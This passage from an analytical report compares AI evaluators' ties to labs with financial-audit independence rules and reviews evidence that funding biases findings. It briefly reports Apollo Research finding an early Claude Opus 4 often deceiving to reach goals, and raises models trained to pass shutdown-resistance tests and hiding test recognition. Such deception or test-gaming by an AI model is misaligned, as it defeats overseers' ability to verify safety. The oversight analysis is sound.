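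The EU makes companies change audit firms after ten years so that auditors don't grow too comfortable. Member states can extend this to 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or 24 if two firms audit it together. American rules require a new partner but let the firm stay. Neither timetable suits embedded evaluation, because people who share an office with a lab's staff every day could become attached to them in months. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware and office space, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

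### Accenture as an example of a business relationship

Accenture would easily pass the fee test. Its annual revenue is about $70 billion. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Even if Anthropic paid its whole $1 billion to Accenture, that would be about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue over that period, so Accenture could afford to lose Anthropic as a client.

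Accenture's other business with Anthropic is the problem. Rule 2-01 forbids an auditor from having "any direct or material indirect business relationship" with its client, except when the auditor provides professional services or buys from the client as an ordinary consumer. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on its Claude models. The two companies said they would invest together in a development centre inside Accenture, sell a joint product to heads of corporate technology, and develop products for banks, hospitals and governments. Accenture now advertises Cyber.AI, a cybersecurity platform it launched with Anthropic.

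Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. That might count as an ordinary purchase, although Amodei called it Anthropic's largest deployment ever, but the joint products and shared investment clearly would not. If Accenture's evaluators reported that Claude was unsafe, its salespeople would have to explain the report to customers who had bought Claude on Accenture's advice. Under the international code, this is both a self-interest threat and an advocacy threat. Accenture would have a similar problem at OpenAI, with which it had announced a comparable partnership a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025).

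Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the evaluation, so Accenture could argue that the people testing Claude are separate from those selling it. That separation may help with independence in fact, especially if nobody at Faculty earns a bonus from Claude sales. But it would not satisfy Rule 2-01, which defines a firm to include its "departments, divisions, parents, subsidiaries, and associated entities."

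Anthropic has defended its decision to pay Accenture directly. In its September announcement, Anthropic noted that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. According to The Straits Times, it said that the "importance and urgency of this work" justified direct funding for now, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Until pooled money exists, Anthropic plans to use different funding arrangements for different evaluators, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. The deal is also non-exclusive, so Accenture can work with other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*.

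These are reasonable answers to a complaint about fees. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that it is awkward for Anthropic to pay for the work while saying that the money should come from elsewhere. But by the standards of financial auditing, the fee is the least objectionable part of the arrangement. The joint business would disqualify Accenture, and pooled funding would not change that business.

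Anthropic also argues that Accenture knows how companies use AI in practice. That is a good reason to hire Accenture to test models, but it gives the public little reason to treat Accenture's conclusions as an audit.

### Jobs, relatives and friends

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) attacks AEF-1, the evaluators' own voluntary standard, with a hypothetical case. A man leaves an AI lab that he founded with his sister, gives her his shares and sets up an evaluation organization. Their father, whom they had asked to invest in the lab, funds the organization through his charity. While the brother is evaluating the lab, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with shares to replace those he gave up. He worries that he would lose the job and any further evaluations if he wrote a harsh report.

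Rule 2-01 would cover most of these ties. If the sister runs the lab, her position alone disqualifies her brother's organization, because an auditor is not independent when a close relative of someone on the audit oversees the client's financial reporting. The brother would also have to stay out of any audit covering the time he worked there. The rule expects the largest audit firms to remove anyone from an audit who begins negotiating for a job with the client, and to review the work that person has already done. Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1's check on employment does not cover pending offers, recent jobs, or past consulting.

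Applying these provisions to a lab would require deciding which jobs correspond to overseeing financial reporting. The people who run training, safety testing and release decisions seem the closest match. An evaluator whose sister leads the lab's alignment team would then be barred from the audit, while one whose sister works in sales would have to disclose the relationship.

Rule 2-01, the American rule, has no specific provision on friendship. The international code treats friendship as a familiarity threat, whose seriousness depends on how close the two people are and what each of them does. METR's "strong social ties" to lab staff would therefore be acceptable with safeguards, such as keeping an evaluator away from a friend's project. Rule 2-01 does not directly address the brother's last worry, about being invited back.

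### Free tokens and access to models

Accountants rarely need large amounts of a client's product to audit its books, so their rules have no provision for compute credits. The closest rule is the exception for ordinary consumers, which lets a phone company's auditor use its phones if it pays what other customers pay. An evaluator that bought tokens at the public price would be in the same position.

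Free tokens do not fit this exception, because ordinary customers pay. One could argue that credits are normal for a research organization, because labs give them to many researchers. This argument has some force if the lab runs an open programme with published terms. But if the lab and the evaluator agree on the number of credits privately, the lab can reduce it after a bad report without anyone else noticing.

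Under the international code's stricter provision on gifts, an auditor may accept a gift from a client only if its value is trivial. METR calls its supply of free tokens "significant". Tokens for testing the lab's own model are part of the evidence for the audit, not a gift, but the provision would cover tokens the organization would still need if it stopped examining that lab.

The result depends on whether the tokens count as a fee or a gift. Suppose an evaluator with $10 million in income receives tokens worth $3 million at list price and spends two thirds of them on testing the lab's models. The remaining $1 million equals 10% of its income, which is under the 15% threshold for fees but far too large for a gift. The gift rule seems to fit better, because the lab is paying running costs that have nothing to do with the audit. General research on evaluation methods is a borderline case,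 since it helps the organization examine every lab, including this one.

Access to the model cannot count as a forbidden benefit, because an interpretability audit requires it. But access is also valuable beyond the audit, because a team that has studied an unreleased model can publish work that its competitors cannot, and attract better researchers.

Financial auditors also depend on their clients for evidence, but the law deters clients from exploiting this. If a company withholds its records, the auditor has to state that it could not complete the audit, and the SEC generally does not accept accounts with such a report. A listed company that dismisses its auditor must announce the change within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the auditor. Sarbanes-Oxley also prohibits a company's officers from coercing or misleading the auditor. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1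 cannot address the use of future access to influence an evaluation. It is hard to see how any standard written by evaluators could, because the labs would have to face consequences for using access this way.

### How each tie would fare

The table matches each tie to the closest rule for financial auditors. Where American, international and EU rules differ, it uses the one that addresses the tie most directly.

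| Tie | Closest financial rule | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The lab owns shares, notes or options in the auditor | Rule 2-01: no direct investment by the client | Barred outright |
| The lab's officers or directors own shares in the auditor | Rule 2-01: limit of 5% | Allowed below a threshold |
| The auditor or its audit staff own lab shares | Rule 2-01: no direct investment in the client | Barred outright |
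| The auditor and the lab sell or develop products together | Rule 2-01: no direct business relationship | Barred outright |
| Pay depends on the findings | Rule 2-01: no contingent fees | Barred outright |
| The lab pays an ordinary fee for the audit | International code and EU law: 15% of total fees | Allowed below a threshold, and above it for a few years with safeguards |
| The auditor sold the lab a tool that it must now examine | Sarbanes-Oxley and Rule 2-01: banned services | Barred outright |
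| The auditor sells the lab unrelated services | EU law: 70% of average audit fees | Allowed below a threshold |
| A former lab employee works on the audit | Rule 2-01: not for the period when that person worked there | Allowed with safeguards |
| An evaluator is negotiating for a job at the lab | Rule 2-01: removal from the audit and review of past work | Allowed with safeguards |
| An evaluator has a close friend at the lab | International code: familiarity threat | Allowed with safeguards |
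| The lab gives free tokens for the auditor's other work | International code: no gifts unless trivial | Barred outright, except for trivial amounts |
| The lab gives free tokens for testing its own models | None; similar to opening the books | No counterpart |
| A donor to the auditor owns lab shares | None, apart from the general standard | No counterpart |
| The auditor needs the lab's permission to examine future models | No ban, but laws that protect auditors from pressure | No counterpart |

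### What the comparison leaves out

These rules are one part of a larger system, and AI auditing lacks most of the rest. US law requires listed companies to publish audited accounts every year, so a company can change its auditor but can't go without one. The labs' commitments under the White House Accord, by contrast, are voluntary. In *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, experts warned that without agreed standards and legislation, the labs could dictate how outsiders examine them.

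Financial auditors also have accounting standards to apply. These specify, for example, when a company may count a sale as revenue, so two competent auditors should usually agree. Nobody has settled how much of a model's activity an interpretability team must explain before it can report that it found no hidden objective. The team therefore has to rely more on its own judgment, so its ties to the lab can influence the result more.

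Sarbanes-Oxley also requires a committee of board members who are independent of management to hire the auditor, set its pay and oversee its work. Under Rule 2-01, the committee must approve any other service the auditor sells to the company. By contrast, OpenAI in many cases approves each member of its assessors' teams and can choose which staff they speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The White House Accord's board committee deals only with the auditor's reports, so executives can still pick the auditor.

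The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, created by Sarbanes-Oxley, inspects and can punish firms that audit listed companies, and investors who relied on a careless audit can sometimes sue. No public body inspects AI evaluators, and a member of the public who relied on a bad evaluation would have little basis for a lawsuit. Evaluators worry instead about lawsuits from the labs. The AI Evaluator Forum asks for protection against retaliatory litigation and for funding that continues after an unflattering report.

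An AI auditor could therefore meet every requirement of Rule 2-01 and still be in a weaker position than an accountant with the same ties. The rules haven't worked perfectly for accountants either. TXCPA criticized the 2020 amendments for ignoring whether audit firms adequately complied with the existing standards, and called for more fundamental reform.

Accounting also offers an unflattering precedent for evaluators writing their own standards. Before 2002, the American profession largely wrote its own auditing standards, and firms reviewed one another. AEF-1 likewise comes from the evaluators' own association, which has twelve members. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes overlaps among them. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member, was a founding adviser to Transluce, and Page Hedley, who runs the member organization Guidelight, used to be OpenAI's policy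 and ethics adviser. These connections give the people who wrote AEF-1 an interest in which ties it permits, though they don't make it a bad standard.

Embedded work is more like bank supervision, the comparison Anthropic prefers, than like an annual audit. But that comparison would not loosen the rules on ownership, since bank examiners in the United States generally cannot own shares in the banks they examine. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs also objected that large banks get whole teams of examiners, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab."

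### Would strict rules leave anyone to do the work?

The main practical objection to borrowing these rules is that they might disqualify nearly everyone who can do the job. Many people who can examine a frontier model's internals learned how at a lab, and some still own shares in it. Companies that build interpretability tools need customers, and few organizations other than labs train models worth inspecting. If auditors could have no ties to labs, the field might consist of people who can only send a model text and read its answers. In the invented example in the first section, a clean report from such an auditor was less reliable than one from a skilled insider whom the lab paid.

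Some of these rules would burden the field more than others. An interpretability start-up that turns down a lab's investment loses one possible investor but keeps its engineers. A ban on contingent pay would barely affect it. Individual researchers can sell their shares or stay off a particular audit. Limits on fees and free tokens would hurt much more while there are so few labs, and rotation would be difficult while there are so few experts.

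Financial regulators have made allowances of this kind before. Rule 2-01 exempts an audit firm from partner rotation if it has fewer than ten partners and fewer than five listed clients, provided the oversight board reviews each affected audit at least once every three years. The bans on ownership and joint business still apply to these firms. When the SEC tightened its rules in 2003, it gave auditors a year to finish newly banned services under existing contracts. AI auditors could reasonably ask for similar treatment because their field is young, but the small-firm exemption requires outside inspection, and nobody yet inspects AI auditors.

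METR refuses lab money and relies on philanthropy, which shows that a capable evaluator can find other funding. It is less clear that an interpretability company could, since it has to sell a product. An auditor without ties to the lab could still use such a company's skills by hiring it as a specialist. Financial auditors already hire specialists, such as geologists to estimate oil reserves, and have to consider each specialist's connections to the client. The lab's auditor would choose the questions, repeat some of the tests and sign the conclusion. It would need to know enough about interpretability to notice if the specialist had softened a result.

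## Weighing the evidence that money changes findings

The rules for financial auditors are based on the assumption that money can change what an examiner reports. Researchers have tested it in pollution control, accounting, credit rating and medicine, in a few cases with randomized experiments. Most of their results support it, but researchers disagree about how much the money itself matters and whether the examiner notices its influence. There is much less evidence from AI evaluation.

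### When silence pays

Suppose a reviewer has found a serious flaw in a lab's model and cares only about money. Staying silent pays if:

expected future income from the lab > chance of exposure × cost of exposure

The left side is the income the reviewer would lose if it reported the flaw and the lab stopped hiring it. The right side is its expected loss from hiding the flaw, since someone may later find out.

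The table applies this condition to two reviewers, using invented figures. Each lab pays its reviewer $2 million a year, and the reviewer expects the work to last three more years. In this example, a lab always drops a reviewer that reports a serious flaw, and a reviewer loses all its clients if someone exposes it for hiding one.

| | One paying lab | Five paying labs |
|---|---|---|
| Income lost by reporting the flaw | $6 million | $6 million |
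| Income lost if someone exposes the silence | $6 million | $30 million |
| Chance of exposure | 30% | 30% |
| Expected cost of silence | $1.8 million | $9 million |
| What pays better | Staying silent | Reporting |

Both reviewers would lose the same contract by reporting the flaw, but the one with five clients would risk far more income by hiding it. DeAngelo makes the same argument about large audit firms. If exposure would cost a reviewer all its income, its expected loss from hiding the flaw is greater than its loss from reporting it once the chance of exposure exceeds the lab's share of that income. That share is 20% for the reviewer with five equal clients and 15% for one at the international code's fee threshold. A reviewer with a single client never expects to lose more by hiding the flaw than by reporting it.

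Having several clients probably offers less protection in practice, because other labs might prefer a dishonest reviewer instead of punishing one, as the example assumes they would. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, point out that an auditor with a reputation for leniency can win work from other companies too. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, made a similar point about AI in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), saying that evaluators who depend on large labs for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour.

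Exposure also seems unlikely in interpretability work. Another team could catch the omission only if it had white-box access to the same model and looked for the same flaw. Even then, the reviewer could always say it had missed the flaw. An accident might reveal the flaw without showing whether the reviewer had known about it.

Donors can strengthen the reason to report. A nonprofit whose donors want honest assessments would lose their money if someone exposed it for withholding a finding. But free tokens and early access to models, like fees, give it a reason to stay silent.

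### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The strongest evidence that an auditor's incentives can corrupt its reports comes from factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who measure emissions during the year and report to both the plant and the state regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could ban those that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet auditors and people at the plants said in interviews that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, which was less than the cost of taking the samples, so some auditors presumably never took them.

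Duflo and her colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. In 2009 they randomly placed about half the plants under the new system for two years. It changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
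- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the repeat measurements earned more.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely put pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible and attracted little attention. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Plants also reduced their actual emissions, presumably because they expected the regulator to get accurate reports.

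Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. These firms reported more truthfully under the new system than under the old one, so the improvement did not come from more honest firms joining the scheme.

The trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid, or whether pooled payment alone would make auditors honest, because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package. They argue that the changes depend on each other. For instance, a plant could still bribe an auditor who received a fair fee from the pool if nobody checked the auditor's readings.

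As in Gujarat, the party being examined hires the examiner. AI labs choose their evaluators, often pay them, and face little outside checking of the results. Gujarat also shows that rotating auditors and threatening bans can achieve very little if the regulator barely reads the reports.

The repeat measurements are harder to copy in interpretability. A second team could return to the same chimney ten days later and measure sulphur dioxide again, whereas two interpretability teams can study the same activations and honestly disagree about what they mean. A research group with a public reputation also seems unlikely to invent its measurements outright. The cluster of readings just below the limit is a more realistic worry. Labs set capability thresholds that trigger stricter safeguards, so many results just under a threshold would be a warning sign, but there are probably too few assessments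 so far to detect such a pattern.

### Bias that the examiner does not notice

Gujarat's auditors must have known they were reporting numbers they had not measured. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes a less deliberate process, *moral seduction*, in which professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

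*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments on this kind of bias. In one, 139 professional auditors from a large accounting firm read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. The researchers told half to imagine that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half that an outside investor had. Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor.

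The eight-point gap is more striking because nobody gained or lost money by approving the accounts, and the consent form told the auditors that the study concerned independence and bias. But the gap is not strong evidence on its own. It passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, though not by much, and the result on a second measure, the auditors' own valuations, was not significant.

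The other two experiments used volunteers recruited on campuses and through newspapers. In groups of four, they played the buyer and seller of a company and an adviser to each. The advisers also gave the researchers a private estimate of the company's value, and earned a bonus if it was close to the $14 million that a panel of experts had chosen. In one experiment, the sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The sellers' advisers thought their role had raised their estimates by less than $1 million, and the buyers' advisers thought their role had made almost no difference.

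Taking someone's side seems to have been enough to bias people's judgment. How the advisers were paid had no significant effect on their private estimates. Those on a fixed fee were biased too, even though they gained nothing from a higher or lower price. In the other experiment, a few minutes of friendly conversation with the client made no significant difference either.

This is a problem for anyone who relies on the incentive condition, and for labs and evaluators who point out that pay never depends on the findings. A fixed fee removes a reason to lie but may leave this bias in place. Still, each experiment had only 56 advisers divided among six conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay. The hope of future business was worth at most $10, far less than a contract that keeps a research group open. The advisers had also taken a side before they gave an impartial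 opinion. Accenture, which helps sell Claude, is closer to that position than METR is.

This sort of bias can easily affect interpretability work. A feature might be active both when a model reads about safety tests and when it reads formal instructions. An examiner who wants the lab to be right could label the feature "formal language" without feeling dishonest, and the report would then omit evidence that the model recognizes tests. The accounting cases were also deliberately ambiguous, so the eight-point gap probably applies more to this kind of judgment than to flaws that anyone could see.

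### Fees, ratings and Enron

Records from real audits give less clear evidence than the experiments. From 2001, American companies had to disclose how much they paid their auditors for services other than auditing. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) compared these fees with signs that managers had manipulated profits. Companies that bought relatively more of these services from their auditor were more likely to narrowly meet profit forecasts. They also had larger *discretionary accruals*, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay.

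Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) re-examined the question in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* and found that the earlier results depended on the design of the tests. After adjusting the accruals for each company's performance, they found no systematic evidence that the fees had compromised auditors. The disagreement is partly about which accruals count as normal. A fast-growing company can have unusual accruals for honest reasons and may also buy more advice, so the two can occur together even if the auditor has done nothing wrong.

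*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) says that empirical work on auditing shows such incentives "systematically bias findings" in management's favour. The fee studies do not justify that much confidence. Neither experiments nor company records are enough alone, and *A Review of Experimental and Archival Conflicts-of-Interest Research in Auditing* (Nelson, 2010) draws on both. Comparing lab payments with favourable AI reports would have the same problem as the fee studies, because a lab that spends more on outside testing may also build safer models.

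Credit ratings allow a cleaner comparison, because the agencies changed who paid them. Investors used to buy ratings, but in the early 1970s the agencies began charging the companies whose bonds they rated. Moody's switched several years before Standard & Poor's. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher while only Moody's charged issuers. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

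Duflo and her colleagues cite two other studies that point the same way. Strobl and Xia compared a rating agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake, as we would expect from the incentive condition. Griffin and Tang compared two teams within a single agency and found that the internal monitoring team judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than the more commercially minded team that rated them.

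Rating agencies, like AI evaluators, sell opinions that other people rely on. But researchers can compare the ratings of thousands of bonds on similar scales and later see which borrowers failed to pay. AI evaluators have examined far fewer models, their methods often differ between assessments, and a hidden flaw may never become public.

Enron is the case that most people cite. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million for the audit in 2000 and another $27 million for other services, and in Koivula and Tlaie's account it ignored signs of fraud to keep a valuable client. The $52 million was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so by the arithmetic above the firm had a strong incentive to report the signs. But the partners who handled Enron had a much stronger incentive to keep it as a client than the firm as a whole did, and Andersen collapsed soon after Enron. An interpretability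 organization with many clients could have the same problem if one team's jobs depended on one lab. However, Enron became famous because it failed, and many other auditors sold consulting to their clients without such a disaster, so we can't infer from this case how often such conflicts corrupt an audit.

### Drug trials and the choice of question

The largest body of evidence comes from medicine. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical research, combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by funding source. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

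Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as independently funded studies to find that its product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independently funded studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 manufacturer-funded studies would favour it in their results and about 67 in their conclusions. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate in quality for results and low for conclusions. They could not tell whether sponsorship changed findings about harm, because only four papers had compared those findings and the range of possible effects was very wide.

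The sponsored studies looked at least as good as other studies on most standard checks for bias. Their methods for allocating patients to treatments and following them up were about as good, and their methods for hiding who had received which treatment were better. However, their conclusions matched their results less often. Cochrane's reviewers therefore suspected a bias that the usual checks do not detect.

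A company could get favourable results from well-run trials by comparing its drug with a weak alternative, measuring the outcome most likely to improve, or declining to publish disappointing studies. Companies also have good reason to test products that already look promising, which is an innocent explanation for part of the gap.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, a more recent study, points in the same direction. Among the 409 trials with industry funding it examined, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded only by industry and about 80% of those that also had other funding. The difference might arise because mixed funding makes researchers more independent or because other funders choose different questions, so the figures can't show that adding a second funder would reduce bias.

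Of the ways money can change findings, the choice of question is the most relevant to AI. If a lab lets an evaluator test only whether a model can speed up AI research, even an honest evaluator will report only on that. Similarly, an interpretability team could do excellent work on an older model or an unimportant behaviour while nobody examines the behaviour that matters, and a reader who checked only the methods would find nothing wrong.

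The size of the effect in medicine does not carry over to interpretability audits. Drug companies often run the trials themselves, which is closer to a lab testing its own model than to an outside assessment. Medicine also has shared outcome measures and far more studies than interpretability, which is how researchers could measure the effect.

### Do funders change findings in AI?

No published study seems to have compared the findings of AI evaluations by who paid for them. Existing work on AI funding measures other things, such as citations. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) found that 12% of industry-funded papers from 2018 to 2022 were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. This suggests that any bias in industry-funded research would reach many readers, but it doesn't show that the research is biased.

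*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a paper on natural language processing research, draws much of its case from other fields. It cites Cochrane's earlier drug research and a study of nutrition papers in which the odds of a favourable rather than unfavourable conclusion were about seven times as high with full industry funding. For AI, it argues that researchers need data and computing power that industry controls, which gives universities a reason to keep companies happy. This is plausible, and interpretability researchers who want to study closed models depend on industry even more.

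A simple comparison of vendor-funded and independent studies would be hard to interpret, as research on AI coding tools shows. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a review of that research, notes that GitHub funded some rigorous experiments on Copilot, its own coding assistant. The review relies on independently funded work where it can, including METR's. If the two groups of studies had different results, the funding might be responsible, but so might differences in the programmers, the tasks or the version of the tool. METR is also a slightly awkward example of independence, because it uses free tokens from companies that sell coding tools.

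### Unfavourable findings by evaluators that depend on labs

Evaluators that depend on labs sometimes publish findings the labs would not welcome. The best-known example appeared in Anthropic's own *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025). Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found that it often deceived when doing so would help it reach its goal. The rate was so high that Apollo advised against releasing that version publicly or within Anthropic. Apollo depended on Anthropic for access to the unreleased model, and Apollo's general policy is to charge market-rate fees.

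This is good evidence that Apollo was willing to give a lab unwelcome advice and that Anthropic was willing to publish it. But the advice concerned a version that Anthropic did not release, and Anthropic said it had largely fixed the problem. By the time the criticism was published, it could even help Anthropic by showing that its testing caught problems. Advice against releasing the finished model, given a week before a planned launch, would have been a harder test for both.

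METR has criticized Anthropic's case that automated research posed little risk, as described earlier, and has asked for more intrusive investigations after incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outsiders to examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would work. The answer to either question could embarrass the lab.

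*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that two government testers, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found safety issues in models before release, which developers then addressed. Neither depends on lab fees, but both need labs to give them early access to models. Their experience suggests that relying on a lab for access does not stop an evaluator from reporting problems, at least to the lab.

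The most direct evidence that dependence affects AI reports comes from METR and Redwood Research. According to The Indian Express, they said after investigating the Hugging Face attack that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators had shaped their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, their edits had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

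METR took no payment from OpenAI for that work, but its concern about whether labs would invite evaluators in again still influenced the report. The two organizations deserve credit for saying so, though it is hard to know how large the effect was. The advisers in the valuation experiments also knew that their roles had influenced them, but they greatly underestimated how much.

METR's work with several labs at once may offer some protection. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. If one lab had stopped cooperating after a harsh finding, METR could still have worked with the other three. But all four labs watch how an evaluator treats the others, and a lab that expects harsh treatment can decline to take part next time.

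### Why published criticism proves less than it seems

An evaluator's published criticism of labs shows that it will report some problems, but estimating how often it does so requires knowing how many it found. Suppose two evaluators each publish five serious criticisms over several years. The first found only those five problems, while the second found twenty and withheld fifteen. Their public records would look the same, and the second's might look balanced even if it withheld its most damaging findings.

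Medical researchers have measured this gap for some drugs, because American regulators receive trial results that never appear in journals. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the regulator's files on 74 trials with the published articles. Those running the trials published 37 of the 38 that the regulator had judged positive. Of the other 36, they left 22 unpublished, presented 11 as positive, and published only three in line with the regulator's judgment. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials appeared positive.

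AI evaluation has no comparable set of files. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that labs can ask for an assessment without announcing it, and that they largely control what evaluators examine and what becomes public. Several of these researchers work for evaluation organizations and so have an interest in how the field is organized, but the point is hard to dispute. Contracts can also stop an evaluator from publishing, which makes the missing part of the record even harder to estimate.

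Some findings may never reach the evaluator. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. If Balesni is right that his former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders, evaluators could miss problems that staff already know about, and their reports could omit those problems without anyone suppressing a finding.

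An evaluator may also publish no criticism because it reported a flaw privately and the lab fixed it before release. Counting critical reports would make that evaluator look timid even though its assessment worked. A low count also doesn't show how many flaws there were to find.

A better test, which nobody appears to have run, would copy the repeat measurements in Gujarat. An outside body could plant a known flaw in a model, as Anthropic's researchers did in the hidden-objective exercise, and hire an evaluator that hopes for more work from the lab. The evaluator would not know that the flaw was planted. Researchers could then compare its working notes with its report to see whether it found the flaw and whether it disclosed it. If the lab paid for some trials and an independent source paid for others, enough trials would let researchers estimate how much the lab's money changed the chance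 of reporting the flaw.

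## Checking who controls access and publication

An organization that takes no money from a lab still needs the lab's permission to examine a closed model. The lab decides which models and checkpoints (copies saved during training) the organization sees, what data it can read, which staff it can question, how long it can stay, and whether it can come back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their access "comes at a cost".

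This dependence is harder to list than a fee, which has an amount and a date, because there is usually no record when a lab doesn't invite an organization.

### Why interpretability depends so heavily on access

An evaluator who works only with text can wait for a model's release, when anyone with an account can send it the same questions and publish the answers. According to the survey answers about OpenAI in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), evaluators could publish freely about tests they ran independently on a released model, but results from testing before release fell under a nondisclosure agreement or needed approval.

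Even after a lab releases a closed model to the public, interpretability teams depend on the lab for access to the model's internals. Suppose a team reports that the features it associates with deception stayed inactive while a closed model wrote a safety report. To check this, a second team would have to run the same text through the model and record the same activations. It can't do that without the weights, even if millions of people already use the model. If the lab ends the first team's access, that team can't correct its own mistakes.

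Training data and test records can matter as much as weights. John Steidley of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave an example in TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. A model might do well on a test of whether it resists being shut down because its developer trained it to pass. Steidley argued that outsiders can only find this out by seeing the kind of records that labs are reluctant to show.

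Open-weight models remove most of this dependence. A team can download one, study it for years and publish whatever it finds, and a rival team can repeat the work. But a closed model has different weights and usually different training, so a clean result on an open model is only weak direct evidence about a closed one. Open models are more useful for testing methods. A technique that finds a planted objective in an open model is worth trying on a closed one, but that still requires permission. Open weights also often come without the training data, so they would not settle Steidley's question.

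### Six questions to ask about the contract

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a framework from AVERI, an auditing institute led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage. It defines four levels of assurance and argues that credible audits depend on deep access. To judge how much assurance a particular assessment can give, a reader needs the contract or a good public summary of it. Six questions cover most of what matters:

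1. Who sets the scope? Suppose a lab has completed ten large training runs and one of them went badly wrong. An evaluator who gets full access to one run, picked at random, has a 10% chance of seeing the bad one. If the lab picks the run, the chance depends on the lab's honesty.
2. Who picks the examining team and the people it interviews? A lab has good reason to screen outsiders for security risks, but a veto also lets it keep out its sharpest critic.
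3. What may the lab withhold, and on what grounds? "Confidential" can cover nearly everything that a company has not published.
4. Who approves the text? A *redaction right* lets the lab remove particular information from a report. A right to approve the whole report is much stronger, because the lab can stop publication simply by not agreeing.
5. May the organization disclose redactions and refused requests? If it can't, readers cannot tell a complete report from one with a large gap.
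6. Who may end the work early, and can the organization then publish what it has already found?

The right to disclose refusals helps only a little, because a refusal will usually be weak evidence of a flaw as long as labs have ordinary reasons to refuse, such as protecting trade secrets. Suppose, hypothetically, that one model in five has a serious flaw, and that a lab refuses requests for records 60% of the time when there is a flaw and 30% of the time when there isn't. A refusal then raises the chance of a flaw from 20% to about 33%.

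### METR's review of gpt-oss

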